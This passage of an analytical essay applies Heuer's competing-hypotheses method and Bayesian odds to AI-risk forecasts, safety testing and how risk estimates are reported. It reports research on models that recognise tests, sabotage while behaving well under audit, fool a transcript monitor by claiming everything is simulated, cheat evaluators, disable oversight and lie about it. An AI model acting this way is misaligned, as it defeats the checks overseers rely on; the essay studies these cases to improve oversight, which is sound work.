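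Heuer's sixth step, removing the items that matter most, shows where the camps differ. If the normal-technology supporter deletes the assumption about decades, all four columns tie at one point. That analyst's view depends on the history of electricity and computers, and current evidence does little to support it. The AI 2027 supporter also relies on an assumption, that capable AI will soon speed up AI research, which should have its own row. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* similarly concludes that new data may not resolve the dispute, because each view assumes a different model of how AI research works. If so, a more useful table would break these two assumptions into smaller, checkable claims, for example about how much of AI research consists of tasks with verifiable answers.

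### What neither camp expected in 2026

In the joint essay, both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By October 2026 an AI model had found the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Defenders of the forecast might fairly say that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof, whereas a biologist has to run experiments. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's finding that agents do worse on research without checkable answers. Even so, both camps would probably have been surprised in July 2025 to learn that the result would come more than two years before their date. They had compared the futures they thought most likely, which did not include this important result.

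An event that surprises both camps can still favour one of them. If the AI 2027 team would have put the chance of such an event by 2026 at 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor at 3%, the event would favour AI 2027 by about 3 to 1. Nobody wrote down such estimates beforehand, so each side can now say that the event fits its view.

The AI 2027 team has checked its scenario against events more systematically. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026 the project put it at 70% to 90%. It also reported that the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. The team's largest miss was predicting a rise in how much the public cared about AI, which a survey did not show. Sinha's *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (2026)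 reports that a month later safety concerns dominated public discussion of AI, after a security incident at the software company Hugging Face and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation.

Grading of this kind measures accuracy but not diagnosticity. Benchmark scores that closely matched the scenario would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expected scores to rise. Evidence could count against them if it contradicted their essay's predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained human teams at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that events have already disproved these predictions or soon will.

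The joint essay ended by promising metrics to distinguish the two futures, but no joint set appears to have been published by early December 2026. Each camp has built its own. The AI Futures Project tracks how much AI speeds up programmers. Kapoor and his colleagues began a series of tests on long, realistic tasks, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). They report that in the first test an agent built and published an iPhone app with only two errors. None of the paper's 18 authors is from the AI 2027 team. Each camp is measuring what would be decisive under its own theory, so a surprising result from one may not persuade the other. The Princeton researchers say they would like people who disagree with them on the core team of future tests, which would help.

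### Milestones that would separate the columns

The table below gives invented likelihoods of seeing each of four milestones by the end of 2028.

| Milestone | Normal technology | Control kept | Control lost | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reviewers accept most papers that AI agents write on open-ended research questions | 20% | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Trials find that AI makes programmers at leading companies ten times as fast | 5% | 40% | 40% | 10% |
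| Human reviewers miss a growing share of AI errors while AI makes more of the important decisions | 20% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Novices in a new laboratory trial do far better with current AI than without it | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The first milestone is probably the best way to test which camp is right, because it uses Kapoor and Narayanan's own method. Narayanan (2026) said in a talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that their framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and agents that could do open-ended research would be a step towards one.

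The second comes from the AI 2027 team. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI was doubling programmers' speed, and that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. He expects AI to replace human programmers when the speed-up reaches about 20 times. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to about May 2028. On this trend the speed-up should be about six times by August 2027. If it is still below three then, the trend will have failed.

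Surveys cannot settle how much AI speeds up work at AI companies. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them four times as fast. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Randomised trials inside the companies would be better evidence. Even a large speed-up in coding could leave the pace of research much the same. If coding takes half of researchers' time and AI makes it 20 times faster, research as a whole goes only 1.9 times as fast. The first two milestones should therefore be read together. Their ratios should not be multiplied, because better models would make both milestones more likely.

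*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, suggests tracking the share of code changes at AI companies that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. A company whose share rose from 5% to 80% would be relying on AI to check AI. This would make fast progress more likely, and control would depend on how good those checks were.

Only the third milestone clearly distinguishes keeping control from losing it. It draws on *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes 14 metrics for companies and governments. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The metrics include how often AI systems subvert their instructions, how well oversight worked in retrospect, and how much companies use AI for high-stakes decisions. According to the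 paper, it would be especially worrying if high-stakes use and defects rose at the same time.

Incident counts are easy to misread. If a company recorded 40 subversion incidents in a million tasks one year and 60 in three million the next, the count rose by half but the rate fell by half. Better monitoring can raise both the count and the rate, and a company that stopped monitoring would record no incidents. To measure how much its reviewers miss, a company could plant known errors in the AI's work. If reviewers caught 90 of 100 planted errors in 2027 and 60 of 100 in 2028, their oversight would be weakening even if the number of reported incidents had not changed.

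For misuse, the most useful step would be to repeat the biology trial with the strongest available models. A cyberattack that good security practice could not have prevented would also be more diagnostic than a further rise in ordinary attacks.

A verified slowdown agreement between the United States and China would be a cause of control rather than evidence of it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's team wants companies in several countries to scale up slowly and to be open about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. How much such a deal should change the probabilities would depend on whether inspectors could detect a secret project.

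## Missing evidence and concealed evidence

If inspectors under a slowdown agreement found no secret AI project, they would report that there was no evidence of one. Heuer thought that before analysts wrote such a phrase, they should ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true. Inspectors who could visit every large data centre might expect to find a secret project, but those who could visit only the sites a government declared would not, so their finding nothing would barely change the odds that one existed.

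In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer gave four reasons why an expected sign might be missing. The event may not have happened, the sign may not normally be visible, someone may be hiding it, or nobody may have looked. An analyst who enters "no sign of X" in a matrix has to judge how likely each explanation is under every hypothesis.

### India's hidden preparations

Heuer's example was India's nuclear tests of May 1998. Admiral David Jeremiah, who led an inquiry into why US intelligence had missed them, said the agencies had reported that "there was no indication the Indians would test in the near term". Heuer objected that this treated an unproven hypothesis as a disproved one. He wanted analysts to consider India's motive, opportunity and means for hiding a test, and whether US intelligence could have seen through it. American pressure in 1995–96 had made the motive clear.

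The table below uses invented numbers to show how seeing no preparations should have changed the probabilities.

| | No test planned | Test planned, preparations in the open | Test planned, preparations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Likelihood of seeing no preparations | 95% | 5% | 75% |
| Probability afterwards | 90% | 1% | 9% |

The chance of a test falls from 20% to about 10%, and nearly all of that 10% is the chance of a hidden test. Analysts who considered only open preparations would have put the whole 20% in the middle column and ended with about 1%.

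### A version of ACH for detecting deception

Stech and Elsässer (2004), in *Midway Revisited*, adapted ACH for counter-deception and called the result ACH-CD. They worried that ordinary ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. If analysts judge the posterior instead of the likelihood, a deceiver can mislead them by faking signs they associate with a hypothesis. In the krypton example, a country with no nuclear programme might release the gas to deter its neighbours cheaply.

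In ACH-CD, as in Pope and Jøsang's version, the analyst estimates how likely each item of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true and if it were false. The list includes hypotheses about deception, and the software adds a hypothesis called "Other". It then calculates which observations would change the probabilities most, so the analyst knows what a deceiver would have to hide. Some of these observations are informative when they are absent. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, similarly found that Bayesian networks performed better when they included missing signs as well as observed ones.

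Stech and Elsässer's example was the Battle of Midway in June 1942. The Japanese navy planned to invade Midway Island and expected to surprise the American fleet. But the Americans had worked out over 90% of the plan. They hid their aircraft carriers and faked radio traffic to suggest that the ships were still in the Southwest Pacific, and the carriers then ambushed and sank four Japanese carriers. Pope and colleagues call hiding the truth "dissimulation" and showing something false "simulation". The lack of carrier sightings was a clue for the Japanese, who heard plenty of American radio traffic from the South Pacific but had not sighted a carrier there since 17 May.

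Stech and Elsässer rated 18 items of evidence that Japan had before the battle. When they judged how probable each hypothesis was given the evidence, the hypothesis that the Americans would not respond at all had the fewest items against it, six, while an ambush had seven. When they instead judged how probable the evidence was given each hypothesis, the ambush had the fewest items against it, seven, compared with eight and nine for the other hypotheses. The margins are too small for either count to have alarmed the Japanese commanders.

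They also built a Bayesian network, which separated the hypotheses much more. They gave the ambush a prior of 9%, and the evidence raised it to 10% in April, 70% in May and 98% by 3 June. Going from 9% to 98% requires evidence that, as a whole, favours an ambush by about 500 to 1. The researchers chose the probabilities themselves, 62 years later, knowing who had won. The example shows how the method works, but it doesn't test whether a Japanese analyst would have got the same answer.

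Their distinction between local and global deception is useful for testing AI. Local deception affects a single source, such as an informant who lies for money, while in global deception an adversary coordinates many sources. A single report can look the same in both cases, but local errors vary from source to source, while coordinated deception should be consistent. If ten safety tests each missed a dangerous model for a different reason, they would be like ten informants who were each mistaken. If the model passed all ten because it recognised them as tests, they would be like ten informants who all worked for the enemy.

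### What a clean safety test is worth

Under a concealment hypothesis, the thing studied hides the evidence that would reveal it. For an AI model, the hypothesis is that it has aims its developers would reject but behaves well whenever it knows or suspects it is being tested. Suppose a test catches such a model 20% of the time and wrongly flags a trustworthy one 1% of the time. A clean result has a probability of 80% if the model is concealing and 99% if it is trustworthy, so the likelihood ratio for concealment is 0.80/0.99, or 0.81. For a flag, the ratio is 0.20/0.01, or 20. The table shows how different results would change a 10% prior for concealment.

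| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of concealment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One clean test | 0.81 | 8.2% |
| Ten clean tests, independent | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| Ten clean tests, all fooled in the same way | 0.81 | 8.2% |
| One flag | 20 | 69% |

If the model sees through all ten tests in the same way, nine of the clean results add nothing, like reports from informants who all repeat one rumour. This assumes that false alarms also repeat across tests. If a trustworthy model instead had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each test, it would pass all ten 90% of the time. The ratio would be 0.88, and the nine extra clean results would slightly favour concealment.

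Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 60% of concealing models would recognise and pass every test of a certain type, and the other 40% would fail each test half the time. A single test would catch 20% of concealing models. After ten clean tests, the analyst can nearly rule out the models that fail half the time, but not the ones that recognise the tests. The likelihood of a clean record under concealment cannot fall below 60%, however many tests of this type the developer runs. To get below 60%, the developer needs a different type of test.

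Inconsistency scores do not show this difference, because a clean result is consistent with both hypotheses. Ten clean results add no points to either column, whether together they are worth 0.12 or 0.81.

Developers can estimate the catch rate by testing models that they have deliberately made dangerous. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher who did not know which was which, working with an automated auditor, identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because the incriminating transcripts were averaged with thousands of others. Catching all three is encouraging, but an audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch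 three out of three 5% of the time.

Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteur models to hide, but one wrote in its reasoning that refusing an improper request would build trust if the request was a test, and it refused. Because the refusal was correct behavior, only the written reasoning showed that the model was a saboteur. An analyst needs separate columns for open and hidden sabotage, as for India's open and hidden preparations, because a clean audit is strong evidence against open sabotage but much weaker evidence against hidden sabotage.

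### Whether models recognise tests

A low catch rate like the invented 20% is plausible only if models can tell when somebody is testing them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 746 transcripts to 12 models, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which kind each was. They then calculated how often a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored from 76% (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 89% (Claude Opus 4.6), and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The experiment didn't measure whether models use this ability to decide how to behave.

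A model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it has not noticed the test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal activity researchers can examine. In each one, a simple classifier that read this activity could distinguish test questions from ordinary conversations. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that it suspected a test, and the classifier's scores were almost useless for predicting which answers would give one. The classifier may have partly picked up other differences between test questions and conversations, so its success does not prove that the models knew they were being tested.

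Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test. In ACH terms, the evaluator expected any result to deserve a "neutral" under every hypothesis.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may think that its actions have no consequences. When Anthropic built simulations of its 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs of one scenario, and in all of those runs it treated the situation as fake in some way. Trustworthy models may therefore be flagged more often. If they broke the rules in 10% of tests because they thought the tests were games, the ratio for a flag would be 2 instead of 20.

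### Two clean records

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, with chances to sabotage safety research. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but the researchers read a sample of them and judged every case in it a false alarm, so they confirmed no sabotage.

Several details weaken this as evidence against hidden sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it reasoned in writing first. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so they would have missed most signs of suspicion. Both of the newer Claude models also often refused the tasks, and an open refusal is little evidence of what a model would do in secret.

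The researchers made their test environment hard to distinguish from real use. They took coding tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude and ran them through the environment, and the best model at telling the results from real use was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the models could still pick out the sabotage tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less if models face the same kinds of task in real use, because a model that suspects a test whenever the stakes are high would suspect one there too and should behave the same way. This seems right as long as the model can't tell a real high-stakes task from a simulated one.

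Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of getting away with it. In the public summary *Investigating models for misalignment*, UK AISI says a key next step is to search harder for failures while keeping the tests realistic.

The other record comes from Anthropic, which wrote in September 2026 that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, so the evidence was missing for Heuer's fourth reason, that nobody had looked. Concealment does not seem to have been the reason, because Anthropic found that the models had never tried to hide what they did.

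Anthropic's search for more incidents was better evidence. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including those of a fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four incidents and no others as serious. Because this scan found all the known cases, it would probably have found others like them, but it might have missed incidents of a different kind.

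One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated and the monitor accepted this claim. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing went wrong if the monitor relies on what the model writes about its own actions.

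### A hypothesis that fits every result

The concealment hypothesis has an unfair advantage in a matrix because an analyst can mark any result as consistent with it. A model that passes its tests may be hiding, one that fails a test may have slipped, and one that never mentions tests may be acting carefully. The hypothesis therefore collects no inconsistencies and ranks first or ties for first, whether the evidence is good, bad or missing. This is probably the most serious fault of ranking hypotheses by their inconsistency scores.

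Using likelihoods fixes only part of the problem. The probabilities of all possible results under any hypothesis must add up to 100%, so an analyst who thinks a hostile model might do anything has to divide that 100% among many results. In this table, one hostile model is unpredictable and another imitates a trustworthy model perfectly.

| Result of a series of tests | Trustworthy | Hostile and unpredictable | Hostile and a perfect imitator |
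|---|---|---|---|
| Passes all | 90% | 34% | 90% |
| Fails a few | 9% | 33% | 9% |
| Fails many | 1% | 33% | 1% |

If the model passes all the tests, the odds on the unpredictable model fall by a factor of 2.6 compared with the trustworthy one. No test result would change the odds on the perfect imitator compared with the trustworthy model, so only the prior can make the imitator improbable. Pope and Jøsang recommend equal priors for events that can happen only once. An analyst who gave the three hypotheses equal priors would conclude, after the model passed every test, that there was a 42% chance of a perfect imitator, even though there was no sign that the model was hostile.

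The CIA suffered from a hypothesis of this kind. In the early 1960s James Angleton, its head of counterintelligence, believed in a vast Soviet deception. According to *The Monster Plot* (2011), an article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the KGB defector Anatoliy Golitsyn supplied analysis that fully agreed with Angleton's theories, and the two called the supposed deception the "Master Plan". Yuriy Nosenko, the defector whose case helped interest Heuer in method, then brought leads to many KGB agents. Believers in the plan thought the value of his information only showed how large the deception was. Nosenko's supporters replied that the KGB would not have willingly given up so much.

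Both sides could have marked the leads as consistent with their view, but a genuine defector was probably much more likely than a planted one to bring leads that good. If the probabilities were 50% and 5%, the leads favoured Nosenko's honesty by ten to one.

### Why the hypothesis should stay in the table

Heuer's questions about a deceiver's motive, opportunity and means are a reasonable way to set the prior. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has aims it would want to hide (motive), a 50% chance that a model with such aims can reliably recognise tests (means), and a 20% chance that a model with both would hold back in every test. The prior for a perfect imitator is then 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20, or 1%. Opportunity depends partly on the developer, since a model under close monitoring has fewer chances to act on hidden aims.

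Other evidence can change each of these numbers even when clean tests can't. Li and colleagues' results suggest that models are getting better at concealing evidence, so a clean record from a new model may be weaker evidence than the same record from an older one.

A low prior does not justify deleting the column for deception. Heuer's rule was to keep unproven hypotheses until evidence disproves them, but he would let analysts drop deception once a systematic search had found nothing. That is too lenient, because finding nothing is strong evidence against deception only if the search would probably have detected it. In the India example, leaving out hidden preparations cut the estimated chance of a test from about 10% to about 1%. A developer who left out concealment might likewise treat a clean record as nearly conclusive, and give a model access to systems where even a 1% chance of sabotage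 would be too high.

It is better to keep the column and look for evidence that a deceiver would find hard to fake. Stech and Elsässer suggested that the Japanese could have made a feint towards New Guinea or Australia to see whether the American carriers responded. With an AI model, researchers can interfere with its ability to recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite several experiments that changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by strengthening or suppressing internal signals of test awareness. If, with the signal suppressed, a trustworthy model would still behave well 95% of the time and a concealing one 40%, good behaviour would have a ratio of 0.42, which is much stronger evidence of trustworthiness than the 0.81 from an ordinary test.

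The technique is still crude. When Heidari and colleagues altered the internal activity of models too strongly, the models produced empty or broken answers. Worse behaviour after such a change might only mean that the researchers had damaged the model.

### No AI catastrophe so far

Heuer's question also applies to the fact that no AI catastrophe has happened. This is very weak evidence against a takeover by systems much more capable than humans, because nobody expected one yet. Billions of harmless conversations with weaker systems add little evidence. Like the ten tests that were all fooled in the same way, they have a common explanation, which is that those systems could not have caused such a catastrophe anyway.

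The record does count against predictions of an early catastrophe. If the risk had been 20% a year from the start of 2023, the probability of four years without a catastrophe would be 0.8^4, or 41%. It would be 6% at a risk of 50% a year and 96% at 1% a year. But these calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. That may be reasonable for floods on an unaltered river, but AI systems change so quickly that four years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk in the tenth year.

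People who expect a loss of control also disagree about what would come before it. Some expect smaller disasters first, and others expect AI systems to behave well until they are strong enough to win. These views need separate columns in the matrix, because a lack of smaller disasters is evidence only against the first view. Good behaviour cannot count against the second, because under that view the systems act just as safe ones would until they can win.

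The absence of a catastrophe will become better evidence if strong AGI arrives. The "control lost" column in the catastrophe matrix requires a catastrophe by the end of 2040. Suppose strong AGI arrived at the end of 2030 and, if control was lost, the catastrophe was equally likely in each of the next ten years. Five years without one would halve the odds of control lost against control kept, and nine years would cut them to a tenth of their original value. As with the forecast of Iraqi retaliation, the absence of a catastrophe is evidence here only because the column has a deadline.

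## Reporting the result to other people

Most people who act on a matrix's result will not have helped fill it in. A minister or a company's board may see only a sentence or a number, so an analyst can do careful work and still mislead them.

Heuer's seventh step is to report the relative likelihood of every hypothesis. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* adds that a written argument for one judgment is incomplete unless it also explains why the analyst rejected the others. He thought that intelligence reports had seldom done this. Many analysts felt that discussing alternatives made a report less persuasive, and some feared that a reader would seize on one of the rejected ideas. The reasons for rejecting a hypothesis matter because later events can undermine them. An analyst might think a loss of control unlikely because safeguards have worked well, or because strong AGI seems far away. If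 strong AGI arrived early, the second reason would no longer hold, but the first still might.

### Words such as "probably"

Heuer warned that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55% to an 85% chance. If an analyst writes that companies will probably keep control of their AI systems, the chance that they will lose it could be anywhere from 15% to 45%.

In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of his book, Heuer described an analyst who had written that a ceasefire was holding "but could be broken within a week". When an experimenter asked him for a number, the analyst said he had meant about 30%. A colleague who had helped him prepare the article said about 80%. Until then, the two had thought they agreed. The opposite can happen too. Heuer thought a source was probably genuine, and he argued for months with a colleague who thought it was probably under hostile control.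 When they finally exchanged numbers, each gave their own view a chance of "at least 51%", and the argument stopped.

The chapter also reports an experiment in which 23 NATO officers read sentences that were identical except for the expression of probability, and gave a percentage for each. They broadly agreed about "better than even", but their answers varied widely for other expressions. Heuer thought that readers interpret a vague phrase to fit what they already believe. An ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of an attack on the embassy may take this to mean 1% and do little, or 25% and do a lot. Heuer recommended adding a number in brackets, such as "unlikely (5 to 20%)".

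According to Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can*, Samuel Wilson, who directed the US Defense Intelligence Agency in the 1970s, wondered why his analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did. But weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained and can correct their habits. People who forecast an AI catastrophe get no such feedback, so putting a number on the forecast makes it clearer but not more accurate.

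### Four ways to report the same evidence

Suppose two analysts use the four main columns of the catastrophe matrix and agree about how strongly the evidence favours each one, but differ in their priors. The numbers are invented, and are based on the assumption that one of the four columns will turn out to be true.

| | Normal technology | Control kept | Control lost | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
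| Worried analyst, before the evidence | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Worried analyst, after it | 42% | 25% | 28% | 5% |
| Sceptic, before the evidence | 90% | 8.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Sceptic, after it | 84% | 14% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The shortest report is a single probability of catastrophe, which is 33% for the worried analyst and 2.5% for the sceptic. A decision-maker can compare it with the probabilities of other risks. The evidence raised the odds of catastrophe by a similar factor for both analysts, 1.9 for the worried analyst and 1.7 for the sceptic, but anyone who saw only the two probabilities would probably think the analysts disagreed about the evidence.

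Listeners can also misunderstand what a probability measures. When a strategist on television puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 50%, the number expresses how strongly the strategist believes it will happen, and there is no record of past cases to check it against. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the average viewer takes the number for an estimate of how likely the event is.

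A single number is also a poor guide to policy, because it isn't enough to work out what a proposed measure would change. Malcolm Sharpe, commenting on a post in AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier newsletter, pointed out that policymakers need such estimates. A law that halved the chance of losing control would cut the worried analyst's 33% to about 19%, whereas one that halved the chance of misuse would cut it only to about 30%.

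Reporting only the final number also leaves out the assumptions behind it. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works: technical limits on AI, a ban on research, alignment, or human oversight. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of disaster is 0.5^4, or 6.25%. But some methods of oversight rely on aligned AI and would fail along with alignment. If these make up half of the ways oversight could work, its chance of failing rises to 75% once alignment has failed, and the chance of disaster rises to 9.4%. This correction is unnecessary if the original 50% for oversight already assumed that alignment had failed, but a reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether it did.

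Grossi also considered safeguards that nobody has thought of. If they have a 50% chance of failing, 6.25% becomes 3.1%. If there are four such safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, it becomes 0.4%. He concluded that there is no sensible basis for giving the unknown possibilities a number. This is a good reason to state next to any reported probability that it is conditional on the list of hypotheses being complete.

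ACH usually produces an inconsistency ranking. Suppose the analysts mark rapid progress as inconsistent with normal technology, and the misbehaviour of AI agents as inconsistent with control kept. With medium grades, those two hypotheses score one point each, while control lost and misuse score zero and share first place. Yet both analysts think normal technology is the most likely outcome, and the sceptic gives control lost and misuse only about 1% each. The ranking shows which hypotheses have the least evidence against them, which helps a decision-maker choose what to investigate. It leaves out the priors and the distance between the hypotheses, so it should never appear under the heading "most likely".

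A table of likelihood ratios lets analysts report only the strength of the evidence, while readers supply their own priors. Each entry below is the likelihood of that column's evidence under that row's hypothesis, divided by its likelihood under the normal technology hypothesis.

| Evidence | Normal technology | Control kept | Control lost | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress on benchmarks, mathematics and freelance work | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
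| Agents that cheated or attacked outsiders | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| No catastrophe so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| All three together | 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Readers multiply their prior for each column by the bottom row, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. Both analysts could agree on this table. The approach has a precedent at the CIA, where *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* describes an analyst who assumes each hypothesis is true in turn and judges only how likely the evidence would then be. The article also reports the complaint that most analysts are verbal people who find it hard to express belief as an exact number, and the reply that people have always done so when they bet.

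A hurried reader may take the 2.6 to mean that losing control is 2.6 times as likely as normal technology, when for the sceptic normal technology is about 70 times as likely as losing control. Another reader may start from a prior that already reflects the progress of 2026, then count that progress again by multiplying. Analysts should therefore state in the table the date from which they count evidence, and ask readers what they believed before then. A reader with no prior can't get an answer from the table.

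### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a CSET brief, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting two numbers, Belief and Plausibility, alongside the probability. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you might put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. Belief is the share of outcomes that the evidence definitely supports, which is 1/6. Plausibility is the share that the evidence does not rule out, which is 4/6 because two sides are blank. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance about the three unseen sides. If you had seen all six sides, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be equal.

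Lohn writes such a judgment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. Here is one way the two analysts might have reached their figures.

| | Belief in catastrophe | Certainty of no catastrophe | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
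| Worried analyst | 5% | 10% | 85% | 90% | 33% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 39% | 60% | 61% | 2.5% |

A decision-maker would learn that neither analyst claims much evidence for a catastrophe, and that they differ mainly over the evidence against one. Lohn made the same point about a real study, in which a "concerned" group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. He showed that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.05%, although nobody had asked them for their Beliefs. A 25% estimate could also come from someone with no ignorance, who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain that there will be none. A government might respond differently to that person than to someone who gives the same estimate but knows almost nothing, for example by paying for research only in the second case.

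The method still depends on a prior. The worried analyst's 33% comes from the 15% of the judgment that is not ignorance, and Lohn's formula in effect assumes that the other 85% would divide in the same way. Pope and Jøsang's subjective logic instead applies a base rate to that 85%. Because the ignorance is so large, the choice of base rate largely determines the result. A base rate of 50% would give the worried analyst a probability of 47.5%, and a base rate of 1% would give about 6%.

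Combining the judgments of several experts is harder still. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining probability in each judgment represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each has some reason to expect a catastrophe and neither has any reason against it. If both experts instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, while Yager's rule, which treats conflict between the experts as ignorance, gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that this variation is an important shortcoming. For experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, he recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a result close to an average. It is probably the right choice for most panels on AI risk, because their members have read many of the same papers.

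Plausibility can also alarm people for the wrong reason, because it is close to 100% for any claim that nobody has evidence against, including claims that nobody has investigated. Lohn thinks that large Plausibility numbers may motivate stronger policy, but a reader should see the Belief next to them. He concedes that the pair may be less accurate than a probability because analysts have more practice with probabilities. He suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for an outcome is, and then how strong the evidence against it is, which requires none of the mathematics.

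None of the four formats includes the size of the harm. The catastrophe matrix puts an event that kills a tenth of humanity in the same column as one that kills everyone. A 10% chance of the smaller disaster and a 1% chance of extinction have the same expected number of deaths, but extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. A report should therefore split the probability of each catastrophe column by severity, at least into recoverable and permanent harm.

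### How the International AI Safety Report presents loss of control

Governments already have a widely used summary of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries. They define a loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They give no probability, but write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others find them implausible. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about AI's capabilities, its behaviour and how people will deploy it.

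The section is organised around three conditions that would all have to hold: AI systems with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. Under each, it presents evidence of danger alongside evidence of limits. In one laboratory study, for example, a model copied what it was told were its own code and weights to new servers, but models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

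This arrangement helps a policymaker see where to act, since governments and companies can limit an AI system's access and permissions even if they cannot measure its propensities. But a reader who finds each condition fairly likely might overestimate the chance that all of them hold, a risk that Heuer described. If three independent events each have a 70% chance, the chance of all three is 34%, but people tend to average the probabilities and get 70%. The conditions may also be linked, because people tend to give more capable systems more access, so the analyst should estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

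The evidence also changed within months. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established, examined the incident in its brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026). In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel announced that the three conditions had been met in a real system. Like the Safety Report, the brief gives no probability of a severe loss of control. The panel added that it did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. Heuer draws the same distinction between unproven and disproved hypotheses.

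Readers of either document cannot see how much more likely each finding is under one future than under another. The Safety Report, for example, describes models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, and then made false statements about what they had done. A row for that finding, with invented likelihoods, might look like this.

| Evidence | Normal technology | Control kept | Control lost | Misuse |
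|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory models told to succeed "at all costs" disabled oversight and made false statements about it (reported February 2026) | 60–90% | 60–90% | 80–95% | 60–90% |

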